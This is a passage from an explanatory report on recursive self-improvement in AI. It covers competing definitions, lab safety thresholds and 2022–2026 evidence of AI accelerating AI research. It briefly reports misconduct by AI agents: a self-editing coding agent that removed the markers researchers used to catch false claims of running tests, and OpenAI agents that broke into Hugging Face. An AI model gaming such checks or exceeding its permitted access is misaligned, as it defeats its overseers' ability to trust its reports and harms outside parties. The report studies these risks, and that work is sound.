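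Scales are also useful for describing a change with no obvious starting date. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay from February 2026, says that American laboratories had begun to automate large fractions of their research and engineering. Its author expected their effective workforces to grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, with machines making up nearly all of the total. If that happens, people will still be arguing about when recursive self-improvement began long after it has changed how the laboratories work.

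### A laboratory where people choose the questions

Suppose that in some laboratory AI writes most of the code and runs most of the experiments. People choose the research questions, judge the results and decide which models to train. This is close to how OpenAI described itself in September 2026. Whether the laboratory has recursive self-improvement depends on the definition:

| Definition or threshold | Does this laboratory count? |
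|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026: AI accelerates the development of future AI systems | Yes, if the AI's work saves time |
| Fortune: AI builds the next generation with little human intervention | Doubtful |
| Anthropic, June 2026: AI builds its own successor | No |
| Epoch AI's AL5 in every task | No |
| OpenAI's High threshold | Probably |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Only if a generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
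| Anthropic's 2026 threshold | Only if AI has doubled the pace of progress |

The condition in the first row is easy to overlook. An AI that writes most of the code doesn't necessarily accelerate anything. People may spend the time they save on checking its work, or writing code may not have been what slowed them down. But almost any saving is enough to meet OpenAI's November definition, even if it doesn't lead to further savings, so a loop with a gain of 0.01 would count.

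OpenAI's wording in September was slightly stricter. In Help Net Security's account, AI helps develop more capable systems "that can contribute to further advances". This at least requires the next model to help as well, which makes the process recursive.

Under the strict definitions, any human involvement rules out recursive self-improvement. If people spent one afternoon a year choosing the questions and machines did everything else, Anthropic's definition would still exclude the laboratory, although its progress might be extremely fast. This is a reason not to treat the strict sense as the point where danger begins. Conversely, Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that even fully autonomous self-improvement might not lead to an explosion.

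### Objections to the term

The writer Eryk Salvaggio has asked what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. When Claude writes code for the next Claude, its own weights stay the same. The company's series of models improves, but if each model is a separate self, the older one is helping to build its replacement. GPT-5.3-Codex comes slightly closer to self-improvement, since early versions worked on the training of later versions of the same model, but people decided to use them for this and chose which changes to keep.

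Computer scientists use similar words for much smaller loops, which adds to the confusion. A model may revise its own answer, train on examples it wrote, or rewrite the software tools around itself. Papers call these loops self-refining, self-rewarding or self-evolving. Most stop producing gains after a few rounds and don't lead to a better successor.

I think the objection is right about the word "self" but doesn't affect the feedback loop. The loop's gain is the same whether or not a single entity persists throughout. Good's 1965 argument was about machines that design other machines, so it didn't depend on a persisting self either. But the word can mislead people about responsibility, because a "self-improving" system sounds as if it develops by itself, when a company pays for the chips, sets the goals and decides whether to continue.

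The computer scientist Peter Bentley objects that software can't improve the chips it runs on by rewriting itself, and that somebody has to test whether a new version is better. The need for chips counts against the idea that a program could improve without limit inside one computer. It also raises the question of what counts as human help under the strict definition. If mining copper, building factories and repairing power lines all count, no AI system will build its successor unaided for a very long time. People who use the strict definition usually mean only help with research and engineering, but they seldom say so.

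Testing is the more serious difficulty, because every loop needs a way to distinguish good changes from bad ones. A computer can check whether a kernel runs faster and gives the same output, but it is harder to check whether a research question was worth a month's work or whether a model is safe. AI systems can do the checking too, but then an error in how a system judges improvement can pass to its successor, possibly without anyone outside the loop noticing. People still choose the questions at the leading laboratories, perhaps less because of any rule than because there is no reliable way to score the answers.

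Other critics suspect that the term is useful to the companies. A company that defines RSI broadly can tell investors it is making progress towards it, while telling the public that the dangerous kind is still far off. When OpenAI published its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), and Pachocki's essay on the same day, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called it "RSI day at OpenAI" and guessed that RSI was their new AGI (artificial general intelligence), the loosely defined goal that AI companies had advertised for years. He also noticed that the report didn't spell out the abbreviation RSI.

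Proposals for regulation raise a similar suspicion. Pachocki proposed that voluntary policies such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's could become widely mandated standards, involving outside auditors, governments or international bodies. Large companies that already have such policies would meet those standards more easily than new competitors. But a rule can be good even if it benefits the company that proposes it. The companies have also published things that are awkward for them. OpenAI rated its model High, and Anthropic gave METR the access it needed to dispute one of Anthropic's conclusions.

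### What companies must disclose or pause

OpenAI wants AI laboratories to be required to track indicators of recursive self-improvement and report them publicly. The broad definition suits this because reporting would start now and cover the years in which the loop might be strengthening. Under the strict definition, a company would have nothing to report until AI could build its successor alone. By then, regulators would have no earlier figures for comparison, and people in the company might understand less of what was happening.

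The broad definition is nearly useless for deciding when to pause. If a company had to stop whenever AI accelerated the development of AI, it would have had to stop years ago, and so would the chip designers who used computers in the 1990s. This problem also affects OpenAI's suggestion in November 2025 that the field might slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. The field had already reached recursive self-improvement in the broad sense by then but was still some way from the strict sense, and nobody had specified how close it should get before slowing down.

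Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks attach duties to their own thresholds, not to the term "recursive self-improvement". Anthropic's threshold doesn't require it to stop. According to Rodriguez, the company plans by that point to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at its High threshold and a halt only at Critical. So a laboratory whose AI doubled the pace of research would owe the public better security under Anthropic's policy but might owe nothing new under OpenAI's.

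Companies can also change these thresholds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless in doing so, the company will rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would still prefer that they treat the thresholds as commitments, even in the harmless cases. Companies can have legitimate reasons to revise a threshold, because tests stop being useful and early wordings turn out to be vague. But Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in the same report that judged its models had not reached it, and readers outside the company can't easily tell whether the models would have reached the old one.

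No definition removes the limits on disclosure. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, and it applies most strongly to the best evidence, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research at one laboratory would also help other laboratories speed up theirs.

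## What has been observed of AI speeding up AI development, 2022–2026

By late 2026, few people who followed AI research doubted that AI was helping to develop later AI. Researchers and observers disagreed about how much it sped up the work and whether the speed-up could keep growing by itself. METR, which had the best access of any outside group, concluded that Anthropic's pace had doubled. Studies of real research tasks and comparisons that included other companies generally pointed to a smaller effect.

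### Two loops small enough to inspect

In October 2022, DeepMind's program AlphaTensor found ways to multiply large matrices 10% to 20% faster than the usual methods on particular chips. Such multiplications take up most of a neural network's computing time. But AlphaTensor was a specialized system, and DeepMind did not report using its discoveries to build a better one.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, came closer to a complete loop. It runs on Gemini, Google's family of language models, and it sped up part of Gemini's training. A person gives it a program and an automatic test that scores the program. Gemini models propose changes to the code, the test scores each new version, and the system stores the best versions as starting points for further changes.

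One of these programs decides how to split up large matrix multiplications during training. AlphaEvolve's version made that operation 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The operation must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that.

AlphaEvolve is good evidence that the loop exists, but the gain from this saving was very small. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, a 1% saving adds about 0.06 points, or less than two days of progress at 14 points a year. For the loop to sustain itself, the slightly better Gemini would have to find another saving as large that the old Gemini would have missed. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that each round took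 months.

In the same month, Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and their colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have needed a proof before each rewrite, but this one simply tests the result:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. That agent looks at records of its failures and changes its own code.
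3. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still works.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in public software projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. The agents had given themselves more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to produce several solutions and choose among them. They ran on the same language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, throughout.

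In a control experiment, the first agent made all the changes, and the results improved less. This suggests that the later agents were somewhat better at improving agents, which is what Yudkowsky meant by strong self-improvement. But the first agent was very simple and had easy gains available, and better tools can help an unchanged model only up to a point. The run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours a round, and the model stayed the same throughout. This fits Ord's view that the fastest loops change little of what makes a system good at research.

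Like Eurisko, the Darwin Gödel Machine also found a way to score well without doing the intended task. In a separate experiment meant to stop agents from falsely claiming that they had run tests, one agent got a high score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect such claims.

### Code, agents and hours at the laboratories

The larger loop, in which AI helps a company's researchers develop its next model, is much harder to inspect, and most of the figures come from the companies. According to Anthropic's essay "When AI builds itself", Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

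Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried to work out what this second figure implies about research output. Coding is only part of research, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. For example, if research output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code times the square root of all other inputs, eight times the code yields about 2.8 times the research. Kwa tried several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could produce.

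This conclusion holds only if a line of code is worth as much as before. AI-written code may be longer than necessary, and people who can get code with little effort will ask for code they would never have bothered to write. Kwa presents the result as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures who leads the work rather than how much code is produced. The share led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly almost complete by the end of that year. But the share can't keep growing at its past rate, because it rose more than 26-fold in six months and a further fourfold increase would take it past 100%. The forecast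 therefore depends on how growth slows, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate.

In its November report, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely between kinds of work. The figures below come from OpenAI's own summary, except for two from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

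| Type of task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI's agents succeeded more often at the longer tasks in October than at the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate seems to have at least doubled in seven months. But OpenAI warned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. The success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers had learned to choose tasks that suit them. If researchers had instead started assigning more ambitious tasks, the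 figures would understate the improvement.

The success rates in OpenAI's September report also depend on an AI classifier, which judged whether an agent had succeeded and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Even among successful tasks of four to eight hours, more than half in the previous six months had needed a person to step in at least once.

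OpenAI's researchers used agents far more as the year went on. In mid-August, the median researcher used about $600 worth of computing a day at the company's public prices. By October the median was $2,400 and the 90th percentile was $23,000. Each day, agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of continuous work per researcher, 11 times as much as in May. These figures measure effort, which can rise much faster than results.

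Some signs of faster work are harder to attribute to other causes. OpenAI reports that fewer people were asking for help in one of its main technical support channels, apparently because agents were solving their problems, and that one team had stopped holding office hours. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but the company had much more computing power than in 2025, so it could have run more experiments anyway.

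The agents contributed far less to the main ideas. Researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Infobae reports that another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

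### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Code, spending and success rates measure the inputs to research or its intermediate steps. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR worked with Anthropic to try to measure whether the models themselves were improving faster, using data that no outside group had seen before. According to the summary thezvi quotes, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

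On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, steady progress is a straight line. METR found that Anthropic's line had become 1.9 times as steep since October 2025. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR compares the past year's benchmark progress with what Anthropic achieved in the previous two years.

The estimate varies considerably with the data and method used. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range across analyses and the lower figure when other companies are included.

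| Calculation | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including recent unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest models | 1.7 times |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 times |
| Range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (perhaps 1.3 to 3) |

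The unreleased models matter because they provide the latest data points in the trend. Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Without the unreleased models' scores, an observer could still argue that Anthropic had made one jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. thezvi had always doubted that argument but considered it valid until the scores became available.

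METR was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not started to grow faster, so extra training compute couldn't explain the acceleration. It credited AI with most of the current speedup, but thought other causes had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. For both to be true, those other causes may need to have weakened since then. Suppose they raised the pace by 40% at first. If the pace is now double the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the other causes now add only 20% to the old pace. They could have weakened if, for instance, a new training method brought a large gain that was soon used up. But needing such an explanation makes the 80% figure harder to accept without seeing how METR arrived at it.

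Anthropic's redactions hide much of that from readers. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages. Under the agreement, it could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR admitted the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. METR's staff disagreed about some of the evidence, but the group as a whole believed that the pace had doubled.

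METR had some independence from the company. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Its staff also seem to have expected less acceleration than they found. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had likewise predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi.

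Anthropic's private view was close to METR's. The company had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From one of the indicators in that version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97, which differs from 2 by far less than the uncertainty in either number.

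Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In his statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also cited commercial sensitivity as one of Anthropic's reasons for the redactions and promised that the company would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

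### Why a doubled pace may not sustain itself

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at a leading laboratory, the feedback loop exists and matters, but it may not sustain itself. For example, if software efficiency used to triple every year, it would grow ninefold every year at twice the pace. Growth would then be exponential at a higher rate, but that rate need not keep rising.

A loop that would die out without people can produce such a doubling, since a gain of 0.5 is enough. A gain of about 0.44 would multiply the researchers' work by 1.8, which is roughly what METR's figures imply for AI's share. METR did not measure the gain, so this doesn't prove that the gain is below 1, but the result is compatible with the calculation that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself.

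If AI's help is reaching a limit, the pace of AI development might go from 1 to 2, then to 2.5 and 2.75, and never exceed 3. If the loop is getting stronger, it might go from 1 to 2, then 4, then 8. Both sequences start with the same doubling, but later measurements could distinguish them. METR's main figure is an average for the whole period since October 2025, so it can't show which sequence Anthropic is following.

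METR concluded that growth in training compute had not accelerated, which does not mean that it had stopped. A self-sustaining loop would keep speeding up even if the company bought no more chips and hired nobody. No laboratory has tried halting both, and competition gives laboratories strong reasons not to.

OpenAI came close to a small experiment of this kind in August, when new security rules restricted work on its Astra models. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. According to OpenAI, researchers quickly moved chips to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips, the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu analysed.

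METR saw less reason to worry about such limits. It found no sign that a lack of algorithms, training compute, computing power for experiments or data would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. If that is right, the pace could rise to well over double. But METR was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

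None of these measurements supports the third claim, that growth becomes infinite at a definite date. For that to happen, the rounds of the loop would have to keep getting shorter. Anthropic finished its three recent models a month or two apart, according to The Indian Express, but those short gaps don't show how much each model contributed to the next. A company can also shorten the gaps between models by training several at once.

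### What people report and what they produce

Staff at Anthropic reported far larger gains than METR found in the models. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If AI made progress only 1.8 times as fast, most of the reported gain must either not have been real or have gone into work that didn't improve the models.

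Programmers may overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who brought 246 tasks from public software projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use it.

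AI had sped programmers up in a 2022 experiment by researchers from Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub. They asked 95 programmers to write a short, standard web server program from scratch, and those with GitHub's AI assistant Copilot finished in 56% less time. The programmers in METR's trial were working on large projects that they already knew very well, so the AI could tell them less that was new to them, and there was more about each project that it could get wrong.

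METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. This time, programmers who had taken part before were about 18% faster with AI and new recruits were about 4% faster, though both results were consistent with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many participants had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI and some programmers had refused to join. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing. METR decided to redesign the experiment. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists the new data under efforts to improve its assessment of AI research acceleration.

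The early slowdown is therefore a poor guide to late 2026. Both trials also concern ordinary programming, which is only part of AI research. The first trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower.

Later surveys ask more careful questions. In one by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These figures can differ because people can save a lot of time on unimportant tasks. The respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when it was still slowing down participants in METR's first trial. The two groups were different people doing different work, but the contrast is another reason to treat the larger estimates with caution.

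METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's earlier survey of 16 staff members for its size, its coarse answers and the framing of its questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

Reported productivity gains are hard to interpret partly because people mean different things by "productivity". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a strict definition, under which a fourfold gain is as useful to the company as if all its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Its author considers such a gain very unlikely. An engineer who answers "four times" may instead be thinking about the tasks for which AI was useful that week.

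OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. Researchers who consider losing 40% of the team an even trade are assuming that the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. This is far below the twelvefold claims and close to METR's estimate for Anthropic. The answers are still only opinions about a hypothetical trade, though people may think harder about a question that involves losing colleagues.

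### Benchmark tasks and real research

METR's main measurement relies on benchmarks rather than such opinions, but benchmarks consist mostly of tasks that are easy to check. Companies can train models on similar tasks and use automatic scoring to reward good answers. Progress on benchmarks may therefore be faster than in research, where it may take months to learn whether an idea was good. According to Infobae, METR itself has warned that the index could exaggerate the real improvement for this reason.

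Models are also nearing the maximum scores on benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. When models can do nearly everything in a test, small changes in the remaining hard tasks greatly affect the score.

An alternative is to give AI a real research question and ask experts to judge the result. Kirgis and colleagues did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Such tests are sometimes called shadow evaluations, because the agents work on the same questions as human researchers. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The researchers repeated one of the tests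 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly. Still, the result fits what OpenAI's researchers say about their agents, that they can carry out a plan well but often lack the judgement to choose one. It counts against the idea that AI could already run the loop alone, but not against a large speed-up with people involved, because an agent that does all the engineering could save a researcher months even if its own papers are poor.

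The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues more broadly that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in research. He compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time on benchmarks and in data from inside AI companies. Claude Mythos Preview had reached four hours on METR's benchmark by early 2026, while the company data gave about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had raised the OpenAI figure above the company's own to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates for current models based on benchmark scores were 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one.

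Part of this gap arises because METR measures task length by timing skilled programmers who are new to a task, whereas companies estimate how long their own staff would need. Someone who knows the code well can be up to ten times as fast. Even if this familiarity accounts for a full factor of ten, benchmark estimates are still three to four times too long.

The choice of an 80% success rate also makes the gap look larger. Suppose a model's success rate falls along the usual S-shaped curve as tasks get longer, and the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is a fifth of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. If an extra 15% of its attempts fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a broken tool, the length for 50% success falls by only about a third, but the length for 80% success falls by four-fifths. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, and he says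 the remaining uncertainty does not change his overall conclusions.

The gap also remains at lower success rates. Naam's comparison implies that benchmarks would predict 80% success on tasks of almost nine hours at OpenAI, but in October OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the tasks that took two to four hours. So he is probably right that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate how much research AI can do unaided.

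This may not make the loop weak. A researcher can run several agents at once, check their work and discard the failures, so an agent that succeeds less than half the time may still be worth having. That depends on how hard its work is to check. A failed attempt to launch a training run is usually obvious, but a subtle mistake in an analysis could waste more time than the agent saved.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because at 80% success OpenAI's task length rose much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had predicted. Whether the gap is growing matters more for the loop than its size, because if capability on real research tasks rises slowly while benchmark scores rise quickly, each new model adds less to research than its score suggests. But success rates on longer tasks improved a great deal over the year, so the answer may depend on whether research needs agents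 that are nearly always right or agents that sometimes finish a day's work.

### One company and the whole field

METR's estimate for Anthropic fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from other developers. If AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, AI would have made progress only about 1.3 times as fast. The estimate may have fallen because Anthropic was using AI more effectively than its competitors, in which case including their models hides a real acceleration at Anthropic. It may also have fallen because Anthropic had been catching up with them.

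A company that starts behind can improve quickly by adopting methods others have found, hiring people who know them and buying the chips it lacked. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up this way. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. METR excluded an acceleration in training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Imas and Garicano's analysis does not determine how much of the gain came from AI.

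The starting point also affects the result. METR acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent acceleration would be a return to the normal pace. METR could also have underestimated future progress if automating more of the research speeds it up further.

OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. That is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, and the difference may not be real because the two figures come from different versions of the index and overlapping periods. Double Epoch AI's rate would be about 28 points a year.

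OpenAI's researchers began to use agents heavily only in the summer of 2026, though, so an average that starts in August 2025 would barely reflect the change. That summer the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. When a laboratory deliberately holds back, its rate of progress can understate the strength of its feedback loop.

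The next year or two of data should help distinguish between these explanations. If Anthropic was mostly catching up, its line should flatten as it runs out of other companies' methods to adopt. If AI was the cause, the line should stay steep, and OpenAI's should steepen as its agents take over more of the work.
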